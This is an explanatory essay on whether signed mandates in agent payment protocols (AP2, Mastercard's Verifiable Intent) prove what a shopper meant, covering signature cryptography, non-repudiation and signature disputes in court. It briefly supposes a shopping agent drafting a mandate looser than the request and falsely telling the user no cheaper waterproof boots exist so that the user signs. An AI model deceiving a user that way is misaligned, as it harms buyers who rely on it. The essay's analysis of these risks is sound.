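# Can a signed record show what a person meant when an AI agent wrote it?

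## What is being signed, and who writes it?

An AI agent is software, usually built on a language model, that takes actions for a user, such as choosing goods, filling a cart, accepting a shop's terms and paying. Until recently buyers did all of this by hand, and banks and shops took the press of the "buy" button as the buyer's decision. AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol that Google announced for purchases by agents, starts from the premise that payment systems are built on the assumption that a human clicks "buy" on a trusted website, and that an agent paying by itself breaks this assumption. The usual proposed fix is a mandate, a digitally signed statement of what a user permits an agent to do.

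Mastercard calls its version of these records "Verifiable Intent". In *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*, a talk written for Nordic merchants, Birch (2026) says its purpose is to make anything an agent does traceable to the consumer's explicit authorization. Under the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which Google's agent uses to check out at shops, stored mandates count as evidence of user consent.

The person whose consent is at stake usually does not write the mandate. Under AP2, the shopping agent is the drafter. It assembles the contents once it has determined what the user wants done, and the specification does not cover how it determines this. The user signs on a trusted surface, a screen run by ordinary, predictable code instead of a language model. According to AP2's *Agent Authorization*, the user approves the content there and delegates the resulting mandate to the agent.

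People already sign documents that others drafted. Tenants sign leases that the landlord's lawyer wrote, and online shoppers accept terms they didn't write. But these customers still specify the order themselves, such as a particular flat or a pair of boots at the listed price. When an AI agent acts for them, the agent writes the order too.

### How much agents already buy

Meta's Muse is probably the agent with the most orders at present. Birch gives it 10 million downloads in the United States in 40 days, a figure that goes back to Meta's earnings call of October 21, 2026. But *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg told analysts on the call that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up a Muse agent since September 8. Shopping was the most common use, and the average purchase was over $200. Meta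 also plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps complete a sale, so the company that supplies the drafter will earn money when the user buys.

Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) tracks orders across the merchants that the fraud-prevention company serves. It reports that agent orders from November 26 to 30 were 197 times the level of the 2025 peak season. Muse placed 53% of the agent orders in the week to November 29. The average agent order this season was $218, compared with $98 when people bought directly.

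The base was tiny, however, and the totals still are. Stripe is a payment processor whose Link wallet connects assistants to people's money. It recorded $20 million in agent orders between Black Friday and Cyber Monday, according to a *New York Times* figure cited in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026). A year earlier, Stripe processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds over the same days. The agent orders equal about 0.05% of that amount, or roughly 100,000 purchases if the average order was $200. Link does not handle every agent's purchases. It served about 200 agents in October, but OpenAI was not yet using it for agent purchases, according to *Data* (Konrad, 2026).

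凤凰网's *美国AI代理购物迎“黑五”大考* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the technology site The Next Web, gives a worldwide estimate that agents complete 0.4% of e-commerce transactions and 0.2% of their value. Those shares imply that an agent's order is about half the size of an ordinary one, while Forter finds it more than twice the size. The two sources presumably count different shops and different agents, and neither number deserves much weight beyond showing that agents' share is well under one percent.

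Far more people use AI to help them shop than trust it to make the purchase. *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (Bisaha, 2026) cites a retail federation's finding that 59% of US shoppers planned to use AI for holiday shopping that weekend. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports a survey in which 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task and 23% trusted it to handle the transaction.

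According to Forter, 80% of agent orders in the week of November 23 went through the store's own web pages, where the agent fills in the forms as a shopper would. The other 20% went through a commerce protocol, in which the store gives the agent access to its checkout. An ordinary web form has no place for a signed mandate, so merchants are very unlikely to have received one for most of that week's agent orders, though the agent's company or the wallet may have kept one on file.

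Many agent purchases still need a human's approval. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November 2026, asks the user to approve every purchase. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, thinks this will not last, since an agent that needs approval each time is only a faster checkout button. Wagman, who founded an AI company, expects users to approve the instruction instead of each transaction. If that happens, the instruction will be the last thing a human reviews before the money is spent, so its wording will matter much more than it does now.

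### A pair of boots

Suppose that on the 5th of the month a user tells an agent, "I need waterproof walking boots, about $150, before my trip on the 20th." The agent writes a mandate, the phone displays it, and the user approves it with a fingerprint.

| What the user said | What the mandate permits |
|---|---|
| Waterproof walking boots | Footwear |
| About $150 | Any price up to $220 |
| Before a trip on the 20th | A purchase at any time in the next 30 days |
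| Nothing about shops | Three named sellers |

AP2 would call this an open mandate, which sets limits on a future transaction before a cart exists. A closed mandate covers a single finalized checkout. Each limit in an open mandate, such as the $220 ceiling, is called a constraint.

On the 18th the agent buys a pair of canvas trail shoes for $210, for delivery on the 24th. A program that compares the purchase with the mandate will pass it on every count, because the shoes are footwear, cost less than $220 and come from one of the three sellers, and the 30 days have not run out. But the shoes let in water, and they arrive while the user is away walking in an old pair.

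An honest agent could have made all of these choices. The extra $70 may leave room for tax and shipping. "Footwear" may be the category that the shops' catalogs use, the three sellers may be the only ones whose checkout the agent can operate, and 30 days may be a default that nobody thought about. Somebody also had to turn "about $150" into an exact limit, because a program needs one to check a price. The agent chose $220, which is almost 50% more than $150 and a much looser reading of "about" than a limit of $165 would have been.

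### What the signature does

A digital signature is a number that a computer calculates from the data being signed and a private key, a secret number that normally stays on the signer's own device. The calculation first reduces the data to a digest, a short string of fixed length. (Engineers often call the digest a fingerprint, but it is unrelated to the user's actual fingerprint in the example.) Changing a single character in the data produces a completely different digest. The device then combines the digest with the private key to produce the signature.

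Checking the signature requires the signer's public key, which is mathematically paired with the private key and can be given to anyone. The merchant's computer recomputes the digest from the mandate and uses the public key to check the signature against it. The check fails if someone has changed $220 to $280 since the signing, or if a different private key produced the signature. As long as the signature scheme remains unbroken, nobody without the private key can work out a signature that passes.

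On a typical phone, the sensor compares the user's fingerprint with a stored pattern. A match unlocks the private key, which the phone then uses to sign. The fingerprint itself does not go to the merchant.

So the check has exactly three inputs. Unless somebody copied the sentence about waterproof boots into the mandate, that sentence is not among them, and the arithmetic comes out the same whether the agent drafted well or badly. Wagman makes the point about mandates generally: a signature can prove what a person authorized, but it cannot prove that the agent interpreted the person's preferences correctly. (Even the first half of that needs some qualification, because strictly the check identifies a key and not a person.)

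### Where meaning gets lost

A user who wants something delivered makes a spoken request, the agent writes a draft, the screen shows it, the user signs it, and the agent later acts on it. Part of what the user wanted can be lost at each step, from making the request to the parcel's arrival.

People leave things out when they ask. The user may have wide feet or dislike leather, and not think to mention either. A good shop assistant would ask, but a test that Visa ran in the fall of 2026 suggests that agents often do not. Visa sent 22 agents on 15 shopping trips each for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Wahba reports that only 57% of the trips led to a purchase or even a suggestion that suited the shopper. Many agents misread the shopper's preferences or did not know what to ask, such as whether the television had to work with a games console.

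The same test is relevant to the step from request to draft, where the boots became "footwear". In 54% of the failed runs, 凤凰网 adds, the model went ahead and chose a purchase instead of stopping. That is nearly a quarter of all runs. The test involved no real payments, and neither account of it mentions mandates. A shopper who had to approve each choice might also have caught some of the mistakes. Still, an agent that drafts a mandate needs the skill the test measured, working out what somebody wants, and AP2 leaves that skill outside its specification.

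The phone then has to turn the mandate, a set of fields and values, into something a person can read. If the screen in the example shows "Shoes, up to $220" in large type and puts the 30 days behind a "details" link, the user approves a mandate with half its terms hidden. Trusted surfaces are meant to keep the language model out of this step, but someone still has to decide which terms to show in large type.

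The phone produces the same signature whether the user reads every line before signing or signs while distracted, for example on a bus with one free hand.

Last, the agent acts, possibly weeks later. In the example, it could pick any item below $220 from the footwear departments of three shops, and the signature has no bearing on which one it picks. The user may also have stopped wanting boots by then. If they buy a pair themselves on the 10th, the mandate stays valid into the following month unless they remember to revoke it.

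### Four things "the user's intent" can mean

When a payment company offers proof of the user's intent, the phrase can refer to at least four claims, and evidence for one can give no support to another.

The narrowest claim is that the user, and not a thief or a child with the phone, signed by putting a finger on the sensor.

Another is that this person outwardly agreed. Lawyers call this assent, meaning conduct that the law treats as agreement whatever the person privately thought. Signing doesn't always amount to assent. If someone triggers a signature by touching the sensor, thinking this only unlocks the phone, whether the touch counts as agreement depends on what the screen displayed at the time. Agreement would be much clearer if the screen said "Approve purchase" above the sensor.

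Saying that this person understood what they approved is a further claim. The user in the example may have pressed "Approve" deliberately without noticing that the boots no longer had to be waterproof, or that the agent could still be buying two weeks after the trip.

Finally, the phrase can mean that nothing distorted the person's choice. Suppose that before the mandate appears on the screen, the agent falsely tells the user that no boots under $200 keep water out. The user then reads the mandate carefully and understands the $220 ceiling perfectly, but agrees to it and signs because of the agent's false claim.

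Informed intent combines understanding and freedom from distortion. The person understood the main terms when they made the decision, and nobody had misled them about those terms. Most people would take "proof of intent" to mean proof of informed intent. Mastercard's stated aim of tracing an agent's action back to explicit authorization covers only signing and agreement, and the mandate for the canvas shoes could meet it in full. Whether a signed record can support anything more depends first on what the specifications put into it.

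## How do signed mandates for shopping agents work?

*Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the core text of AP2's current version, divides a purchase among five roles and limits which of them a language model may perform.

| Role | Job | May a language model run it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Finds products, fills the cart and makes the purchase | Yes, this is the normal case |
| Credential provider, such as a digital wallet | Holds the user's payment methods and releases one for a particular purchase | Yes |
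| Merchant | Provides the checkout and answers for prices and stock | Yes |
| Merchant payment processor | Processes the payment for the merchant | Yes |
| Trusted surface | Shows the mandate and obtains the user's approval | No |

The ban on language models covers more than the display. Ordinary code must handle all input to and output from the trusted surface, and the surface may not hand any processing to a model. Ordinary code must also run every check on a mandate, whichever party performs it. For example, a shop can use a chatbot to discuss boots with the agent, but not to decide whether a signature is valid.

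One company may hold several of the five roles, or all of them. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives examples of what could run the trusted surface: a wallet, a card issuer's app, a browser, a phone's operating system, or a part of the shopping agent's app that uses ordinary code. In the last case, the company whose agent drafts the mandate also designs the screen where the user reviews the draft.

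### Two mandates for each purchase

A checkout mandate covers what the user is buying, and the agent shows it to the merchant. A payment mandate covers the amount, the payee and the card, and it goes to the credential provider, the processor and sometimes the card network. This split lets the card network approve a payment without learning what the user is buying.

A digest links the two closed mandates. When the agent reaches the checkout, the merchant signs a copy of the cart with its items and total, and both mandates contain the digest of that signed copy. If the merchant then raises the price, the new cart's digest won't match the one in the mandates.

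### When the user approves the cart

Suppose the agent in the boots example finds a waterproof pair for $160 while the user is still holding the phone. AP2's *Flow Examples* gives roughly this sequence:

1. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant returns the signed copy.
2. The agent asks the credential provider which payment methods are available and picks one.
3. The agent writes the two closed mandates and passes them to the trusted surface.
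4. The trusted surface displays them, checks who the user is (by fingerprint, for example) and asks for consent. It then signs both mandates and returns them to the agent.
5. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and issues a payment token, a stand-in for the card number.
6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the merchant, which compares the mandate with the current cart and starts the payment.
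7. The processor checks the payment mandate and the digest. Signed receipts from the merchant and the processor go back to the agent.

The agent has little room to misdescribe the purchase here, because the items and the total come from the merchant's signed cart. The agent may have picked bad boots, but the user can check the actual pair and price before approving. The protocol adds fairly little in this case, and AP2's designers note that an ordinary web checkout can often do the same job.

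### When the user has left

In the autonomous flow, the user signs before a cart exists. The agent writes an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate. The trusted surface shows them to the user, obtains approval and signs them, and the user then leaves. Both mandates contain the agent's public key, so a thief who copies them can't use them without the agent's private key.

Later, the agent fills a cart and gets a copy signed by the merchant. It writes the closed mandates for that cart and signs them itself. The merchant and the payment companies each receive the open and closed mandates that concern them. They check the signature on each mandate, then check that the purchase satisfies every constraint.

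The user has signed only for the limits, and the agent signs for the actual purchase. In the constraint check, the program compares the purchase with a list of limits that the agent wrote, yet AP2's core text describes this check as a way to verify that the purchase matches the user's intent.

The agent must reveal only the constraints that a recipient needs. A shop can confirm that it is one of the permitted sellers without learning who the others are. The price ceiling is in the payment mandate, so the shop normally doesn't learn that the user would have paid up to $220. This seems like an advantage over telling a salesperson one's budget.

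A merchant that doubts whether an open mandate covers the cart can return an error that brings the user back to approve the closed mandates. AP2 recommends that an open mandate last for the shortest time in which the agent can finish the task. The mandates in the documentation's worked examples expire after one hour, while the mandate for the boots lasted 30 days.

### What an open mandate can express

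AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines just two constraints on the contents of the cart: a list of permitted merchants, and a shopping list in which each line has a quantity and a set of acceptable item numbers. A cart passes if a program can assign every item to a line that accepts it, with each line receiving exactly its quantity. If one line is for one pair of red or blue shoes and another is for one pair of socks, a cart with red shoes and socks passes, but one with red shoes and blue shoes fails, as does one with only red shoes.

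The AP2 documentation defines eight more constraints for payments. They cover the price range, the permitted payees, the payment methods, the payment services, how often the agent may pay again, the total across repeated payments, the payment date, and the link to the matching open checkout mandate.

None of these describes a product category, so the "footwear" line in the boots example goes beyond the standard vocabulary. An agent could write a much better mandate within the standard by listing the item numbers of, say, six pairs of waterproof boots, and the canvas shoes would then fail the check. But the specification makes constraints optional, so the agent could also leave out the item list, and then anything under $220 from the three shops would pass, including a tent. The agent's drafting determines which of these mandates the user gets to sign.

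Other parts of the request are harder to write down. Each entry on the item list has a number and a title, but no field for "waterproof". The date constraint limits only when the payment happens, so it can't require the parcel to arrive before the shopper leaves on the 20th.

One of the documentation's own examples has the same problem. A user wants two concert tickets as soon as they become available, close to the main stage, for no more than $1,000. The $1,000 is easy to express as a price limit. But there is no standard constraint for closeness to the stage, and the agent may be unable to list acceptable seats by number before the sale opens.

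Developers can define new constraints if they give each one an exact rule for checking it. AP2's verification rules require a recipient to treat any constraint it doesn't recognize as failed. This is the safe choice, since otherwise a shop could ignore constraints it didn't recognize. But an agent that adds a "waterproof" constraint can't complete an autonomous purchase at any shop whose software doesn't support that constraint, so agents will probably stick to prices, shops and item numbers.

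(Even a price limit takes some care to write. The field holds a whole number of cents, yet the documentation's example of it gives the maximum as 100.50.)

### Who writes and who signs

There are many steps for checking a mandate but very little guidance on drafting one. The documentation's list of the agent's tasks has a single line on determining what the user intends, and the core text treats the details as out of scope. For autonomous purchases, the agent must also repeat its interpretation of the request back to the user, who must approve it. This would catch many simple misunderstandings, but its weakness is that the agent that misread the request also words the repetition.

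AP2 defines the trusted surface as a screen that all parties trust to obtain "informed user consent", but it gives no test for "informed". It has no rules on which terms must be prominent, how long they must stay on the screen, or whether the user must show any sign of understanding them. Merchants and payment companies later check signatures, digests, dates and constraints, but not whether the user understood the terms.

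The signature itself may also come from somewhere unexpected. AP2 allows two arrangements:

- An outside issuer that the merchant already trusts gives the user a digital credential, which the trusted surface holds and uses to sign. A single credential can serve many different agents.
- The agent's provider runs the trusted surface itself. After the user approves, the provider signs the mandate with its own key.

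In the second arrangement, the key that the flow descriptions label as the user's belongs to the company, as AP2 notes in passing. The documentation's worked examples of open mandates also carry a provider's key. In the boots example, by contrast, the phone held a private key for its owner. A valid signature from the provider shows that the provider's system recorded an approval. Anyone relying on the signature must trust the provider that a person gave that approval, and the provider must prevent the agent from accessing the key.

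A provider-signed mandate is still better evidence than a note in the provider's files, because the merchant and the payment companies get their own copies at the time of purchase, and the provider can't secretly change those after a complaint. But a dispute may well be between the user and the provider, and then the main evidence of what the user approved comes from the provider.

### The description that version 0.1 carried

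The first version of AP2, which Google announced in September 2025, handled autonomous purchases with an "Intent Mandate". The mandate could specify product categories or exact items, and criteria such as whether the purchase was refundable. In a field called "Prompt Playback", the agent described its understanding of the request in ordinary language. The user signed this description along with the rest of the mandate, and the merchant read the description to decide whether it could fill the order.

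In version 0.2, an open checkout mandate serves this purpose instead, and the standard fields no longer include a description in ordinary language. The agent must still repeat the task back to the user, but the signed record doesn't have to include what the agent said.

The old field would have helped the person with the canvas shoes. If the agent had written "waterproof walking boots for a trip on the 20th" in it, anyone who later compared that sentence with the shoes would have seen the problem. But the field held the agent's paraphrase, not the user's actual words, so an agent that had already lost the detail about rain would have written "walking shoes".

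There were good reasons to replace prose with exact constraints. Two shops can interpret "close to the main stage" differently, and a program can't enforce it without making a judgment. Item numbers and price limits mean the same to every recipient. A free-text description may also reveal more about the user to a merchant than the sale requires. However, the record now leaves out the parts of a request that don't fit into an exact constraint, and those parts often determine whether the buyer is happy with the purchase. Keeping a description for people to read alongside the constraints for programs to check would have avoided most of this loss.

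### Verifiable Intent

Mastercard's version, developed with Google, does keep some description. The overview in the project's repository, *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), describes a draft specification in which up to three layers of signed data link the card to the purchase. Each layer contains the public key needed to verify the signature on the next.

| Layer | Signer | Main contents | Lifetime |
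|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Credential provider | Email address, last four digits of the card, the device's public key | About a year |
| 2, user present | User's device | Final cart and payment | About 15 minutes |
| 2, autonomous | User's device | Constraints and the agent's public key | 24 hours to 30 days |
| 3, autonomous only | Agent | Final payment for the network, final cart for the merchant | About 5 minutes |

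To check an autonomous purchase, the card network first verifies the credential provider's signature on layer 1, which contains the device's key. That key must match the signature on layer 2, which contains the agent's key, and the agent's key must match the signature on layer 3. When the user is present, there is no layer 3, because the user confirms the final values and the agent only passes them along. The project's example of this mode is "Buy these 3 tennis balls for $5.99." Its example of an autonomous purchase is a racket and some balls for less than $300 from one named shop.

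The user's own device signs layer 2 in both modes, so this chain is better evidence than a mandate that the agent's provider signed. Layer 2 can last at most 30 days, the lifetime used in the boots example.

In Mastercard's overview, programs enforce limits on the amount, payee and merchant at the time of purchase, while the product's name, brand, color and size are descriptive fields that only provide context. If a user asks for size 10 boots and the agent buys size 8 from the right shop at the right price, all three checks pass. The wrong size may be obvious to anyone who reads the record after a complaint, but the checks do not stop the purchase.

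A careful drafter can narrow this gap by listing specific item numbers. The project's constraints also include permitted items, and shops often give each size its own item number, as in AP2's example of a sneaker whose number ends in "womens_9_0". If the mandate lists that number, a program can check the size. A wish such as "comfortable for wide feet" has no item number, so it would stay in the descriptive part or disappear.

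The problem described in the overview is that nobody in the transaction can verify that the agent's actions reflect the user's wishes. The solution it describes is narrower, because the chain provides evidence only that the actions stayed within the scope the user delegated. That evidence shows that the actions reflect the user's wishes only if the scope does too.

### Work at the standards bodies

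Google and Mastercard have contributed both specifications, AP2 and Verifiable Intent, to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, which let people log in with a device instead of a password. The alliance's chief technology officer, Kaushik, calls AP2 the layer for mandates and coordination and Verifiable Intent the layer for evidence. The parties would use AP2 to define and pass on a permission, and Verifiable Intent to prove it later. The FIDO Alliance says a Verifiable Intent record combines the consumer's identity, the instructions to the agent and the resulting transaction, and that the consumer must complete a biometric step before the agent can buy. Kaushik worries most that separate protocols will come to represent consent and constraints in incompatible ways.

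EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for chip cards, has proposed "Intent Services" that would let the companies in a card payment register what a consumer authorized and look it up before, during or after the transaction, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). EMVCo may also develop ways to identify agents and to flag their part in a payment. A lookup service would be useful in disputes because AP2 has no automated way to fetch a checkout mandate from the merchant or the agent. AP2's designers say that automating this step would help a great deal.

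*Problem Statement* (Yossif, 2026) is a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. It is one person's submission, and no working group has adopted it. The draft distinguishes an authorized agent from an authorized action. A person grants authority, and the agent acts later, when the person is absent. The agent's login shows that somebody gave it authority at some point, but not that this order, from this seller at this price, falls within what the person signed.

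Yossif thinks existing tools leave that gap open. An access token can allow an agent to place orders, but it doesn't distinguish a $20 order from a $2,000 one. An audit log records what happened, but the system that acted also wrote the log, so it is only that system's own account. (The same problem applies, to a lesser degree, to a mandate that the agent's own provider signed.) Payment mandates connect the action to the permission, but only for payments. An agent that exports data or changes a computer's settings needs something similar.

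Yossif sets six requirements for a solution:

- It must bind the action's exact details to the limits that the person signed.
- Any verifier must reach the same verdict without consulting the agent.
- If the check fails or can't be completed, the action is unauthorized.
- Outsiders must be able to verify the result without trusting the system that acted.
- The method must not depend on one data format or agent framework.
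- It should be able to send borderline cases back to the person without asking about every action.

For purchases, AP2 seems to come close to meeting most of the six requirements. Yossif also warns that any solution makes the mandate itself the target, and lists four dangers: an attacker could forge a mandate, replay an old one, substitute a different one, or widen a mandate's limits after the user signs it. The list doesn't include a mandate that was already too broad when the user signed it, which would satisfy all six requirements.

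### The designers' case

The strongest case for mandates comes from comparing them with current practice. Forter found that most agent orders go through ordinary web forms, so the merchant gets a card number and a delivery address. If the buyer complains, the only record of the instructions may be a conversation on the agent company's servers, where the merchant can't see it and the company can edit it.

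AP2's designers summarize their approach as "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action". They argue that language models produce ambiguous output and sometimes invent things, so payments shouldn't depend on inferring what the user wanted from that output. They want the user to approve exact terms in advance and ordinary code to enforce them. If the agent later forgets the budget and tries to buy $260 boots, the purchase will fail the check, however persuasive the agent's reasoning.

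AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* treats every agent as a potential attacker and relies on the constraints to limit the worst outcome. In the boots example, the damage can't exceed $220 if the mandate allows only one purchase and the payment companies enforce that limit. Many people would happily accept that risk to avoid having to shop. Asking them to approve each cart would remove much of the risk, but would defeat the purpose when the task is to wait for a price drop or buy tickets the moment they go on sale.

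Mastercard makes a similar case with more emphasis on trust. Fourez (2026), the company's chief digital officer, writes in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* that everyone needs "facts — not guesswork" when something goes wrong. Consumers would get evidence of what they authorized, merchants would know that an agent had permission to buy, and banks could tell legitimate orders from fraud. Fourez also asks how people can know that an agent is doing exactly what they asked and nothing more. Mandates are good for showing that an agent stayed within its limits, at least for prices and shops, but much weaker for showing that it did exactly what the person asked.

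The same limit applies to hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up. The AP2 documentation cites the user's signed mandate as the safeguard against incorrect purchases by a hallucinating agent. The mandate is a good safeguard against mistakes the agent makes after the user signs. But if the agent invents a detail while drafting the mandate, that detail becomes one of the terms, and later checks will enforce it. The user's last chance to catch the error is when reviewing the mandate on the trusted surface.

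The designers' formal claim, which is more modest than the marketing, is that mandates supply supporting evidence in a dispute and the payment networks decide who bears the loss. AP2's core text, however, calls the combined mandates and receipts a "non-repudiable" picture of the transaction, meaning that nobody involved could credibly deny their part in it. Whether this is true of the user depends on how much a valid signature proves about the person whose name is on it.

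## What does a digital signature prove, and what can its owner still deny?

A valid digital signature proves that a particular private key was used to sign particular data, and that the data has not changed since. This is very strong evidence about the data but weaker evidence about who signed it, because any person or program with access to the key can produce an equally valid signature. A handwritten signature, by contrast, is hard to forge well but does little to stop someone from adding a clause higher up the page.

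Getting from "this key signed this data" to "this person meant this" takes several more facts. For the person who ended up with canvas shoes, they would be:

- The key was theirs. A wallet or card issuer has to vouch for this, since a key is only a number.
- They controlled the key on the 5th. A partner who knew the phone's passcode, or a thief who had copied the key, could have produced the same signature.
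- The phone was sound. Malicious software might have triggered a signature by itself, or swapped one mandate for another on the way to the key.
- The screen matched the data. If the mandate said $220, so did the screen.
- They understood what they read, including what "footwear" would allow.

The mathematics of the signature doesn't prove any of these, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as the design of the phone or the wallet's records. Most of the time all but the last are true, and a valid signature makes it quite likely that the owner approved something. But people rarely dispute ordinary purchases, so stolen keys, infected phones and misleading screens will be much more common among disputed signatures than among signatures in general.

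### Two meanings of non-repudiation

In academic cryptography, "non-repudiation" meant only that the signature algorithm is unbreakable, so a third party can't forge a signature. *Ten Risks of PKI* (Ellison and Schneier, 2000) objected to vendors' broader use of the word. PKI, or public-key infrastructure, is the system in which an authority issues certificates stating who owns each public key. Vendors lobbied for laws that would stop the owner of a certified key from disowning anything signed with it. Utah and Washington had such laws at the time, which made the owner responsible even if a virus had done the signing.

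In law, repudiating a signature means denying it. Anyone can do that, and the law then decides whether the denial succeeds. The person may claim that the signature is a forgery, or admit making it but claim that someone obtained it through fraud, undue influence or an unfair advantage over a weaker party. Cryptography rules out forgery by someone who lacks the key, but not by someone who stole it. It doesn't address fraud, so a signature that an agent obtains by lying about the price of waterproof boots is still cryptographically valid.

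Slaw's *The Myth of Non-Repudiation* (2012), a legal commentary, attributes the ambitious use of the term "non-repudiation" to engineers and e-signature vendors' marketing staff. Some designers reduced non-repudiation to a single bit in a certificate, which the issuer can switch on. The issuer does this before the owner has signed anything, so the bit can't record who held the phone on a given day or what was on its screen.

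AP2's core text applies the word to the combined record of a transaction, which is reasonable for the merchant, who would struggle to disown a cart that it signed. But AP2's general documentation goes further and promises "non-repudiable proof of intent from the user". That would require every item on the list above to be true, and the protocol's checks fully cover none of them.

Bohm, Brown and Gladman (2000), in *Electronic Commerce*, distinguish the technical conclusion that the apparent signer very probably made a signature from the legal conclusion that the apparent signer is bound by it, whether or not they made it. Lawyers and engineers who overlook the difference, they write, have arguments that "pass through one another like angry ghosts". A contract can bind a customer to whatever a badly designed system recorded, and even the best signature scheme binds nobody until a contract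 or law gives it that effect.

### Who has to prove it?

Bohm and colleagues were mainly interested in English banks. If a bank pays a forged check, it must put the money back in the customer's account, however good the forgery was and however carefully the bank looked at it. This follows from a more general rule of English law: when someone denies a signature, the party relying on it must prove that they made or authorized it. The rule doesn't make denial easy. A bank that produces a convincing signature and an expert witness will usually beat a customer who has only their word. (The experts are fallible too. In controlled trials, professional document examiners attributed 6.5% of documents to the wrong writer.)

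Some banks dropped this rule when they moved online. Egg, an early internet banking service, made customers responsible for any instruction it acted on before they reported a problem, even if somebody else had given the instruction. It also treated its own records of online instructions as conclusive unless they contained a clear mistake. According to FIPR's *Who Carries the Risk of Fraud in Online and Internet Banking?*, a summary of the same research, customers of some banks could escape liability only by proving fraud themselves, and in the worst case even proof would not help them. Better security can't explain the change, because the bank and the customer both hold the password and either could leak it.

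Bohm and colleagues describe a case that shows how hard it can be for a customer to dispute a bank's records. A police constable complained that someone else had made cash machine withdrawals from his account. The bank replied that nobody else could have made them, and a court convicted him of attempted fraud. Evidence at the trial showed that the bank changed its cash machine software as often as twice a week with no independent checks. An appeal court overturned the conviction after the bank refused to give evidence about its computers to the defense. A customer would be in much the same position as the constable if they disputed a mandate that the agent's provider had signed with its own key.

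Kaner's *E-Commerce Provisions in the UCITA and UETA* compares the drafts of two 1999 US model laws that took opposite approaches to stolen signing keys. Under the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA), a person who had agreed to a signing procedure with a seller would be liable for orders a thief placed with their key, unless they could prove that the thief had not obtained it from a source they controlled. To prove that, they would first have to identify the thief. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a signature belongs to a person if it was that person's act. Anyone may prove this in any way, including by showing how well the security procedure works.

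UETA's early drafts attached legal presumptions to more secure signatures, but *Despatches from the Front* (Winn and Pullen, 1999) reports that the committee removed them. Nearly every state has since adopted UETA, while almost none has adopted UCITA. So an American merchant with a signed mandate can't simply show that the customer's key signed it and leave the customer to prove otherwise. The merchant can offer the phone's secure hardware and the fingerprint check as evidence, and a court would probably find them persuasive.

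Under the EU's eIDAS Regulation on electronic identification and signatures, the highest grade of signature, called "qualified", has the same legal effect as a handwritten one. The signer needs a certified device and a certificate from a supervised provider. But people can deny handwritten signatures too, and eIDAS leaves national law to decide who must then prove what. For a company's qualified electronic seal, eIDAS does expressly require courts to presume that the seal is intact and came from that company. If a provider put such a seal on a mandate, courts still wouldn't have to presume anything about the user. AP2 doesn't require a qualified signature or seal.

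### Two denials that worked

Two Australian disputes show courts applying the older rule to signing services. ERA Legal's *Electronic Signature Enforcement Exposure* describes a company that applied to a supplier for trade credit and had to provide personal guarantees from its three directors. The guarantees carried electronic signatures made through HelloFax, and the company's administration manager witnessed them digitally. When the company failed to pay about $900,000, the supplier won default judgments against two of the directors. The third, Mr. Crocker, said that someone had applied his signature without his knowledge or authority.

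Crocker won. The supplier argued that it had reasonably relied on the signature, but Allens' *E-signature a case study but not a test case* (2016) explains that this didn't matter, because Crocker had done nothing to represent to the supplier that the signature was his. He also hadn't approved the guarantee afterward. There was no evidence that he had received the emails about it. He later used the signing system and would have seen a list of signed documents there, but the list called this one a "credit application", so even a careful reader would not have learned that it guaranteed the company's debts. A purchase history with the entry "Shoes, up to $220" would be similarly weak evidence that the user knew about the 30 days.

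In the other case, a creditor relied on a guarantee signed through DocuSign to try to keep a caveat, a notice that blocks dealings with land. Min-IT's *Western Australia Supreme Court rules Docusigned signature on document invalid* quotes the judge as saying that the creditor should have taken some steps to verify that the guarantor consented to the use of her electronic signature. The creditor had no evidence of this, so it failed to show that its claim was likely enough to succeed to justify the caveat. The ruling is narrower than the headline suggests, since the judge was deciding whether the caveat could stay, not whether the guarantee was void.

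We can't learn much from either case about a private key locked inside the signer's own phone. Anyone who can get into the signer's account on an online signing service can often add the signature. A payment company with a mandate signed on the user's own device would have a much better case than Crocker's supplier did. A mandate that only the provider signed is closer to the Australian case, because the link to the user is again someone else's record that the user agreed.

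### What you see is what you sign

The user might instead admit touching the sensor but say the screen showed something else. Engineers call the relevant requirement "what you see is what you sign". According to Cryptomathic's *What is WYSIWYS?*, the company's founder, Peter Landrock, and its chief technology officer, Torben Pedersen, coined the phrase in 1998. They wanted to demonstrate that the text on the signer's screen is authentic, and that the user can sign only if nobody has tampered with it. Cryptomathic sells a product for this purpose and admits that the goal can be difficult to achieve.

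Taken literally, the goal is impossible. Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, point out that a signer never sees the bits that the device signs, only one way of presenting them. They break the requirement into two parts. The component that draws the screen and the component that signs must receive exactly the same string of bits. Then the presentation must preserve the meaning, which they write as

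F_S(doc) ≡ F_V(doc)

Here doc is the string of bits, F_S is everything the signer's equipment does to make it readable, and F_V is the same for the verifier, who checks the signature later. ≡ means that the two results have the same meaning. This has to hold for every verifier, on any equipment, at any time after signing. The results don't have to look alike. A fax of an order is blurrier than the original, but it is still a good order if the recipient can confirm that it is complete and unambiguous.

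Ordinary documents can fail this test. A contract may contain white text on a white background. It may also display text from a linked file, so someone can later change what the contract shows by editing that file, and the signature will stay valid.

Mandates are simpler than word-processor files, but a screen still has to translate them for the user. In one of AP2's examples, the expiry time is 1777329789, a count of seconds that the screen would have to show as the evening of April 27, 2026. In the same example, the sneaker whose item number contains its size is titled "SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold". If the screen shows only the title, the user approves a size they can't see.

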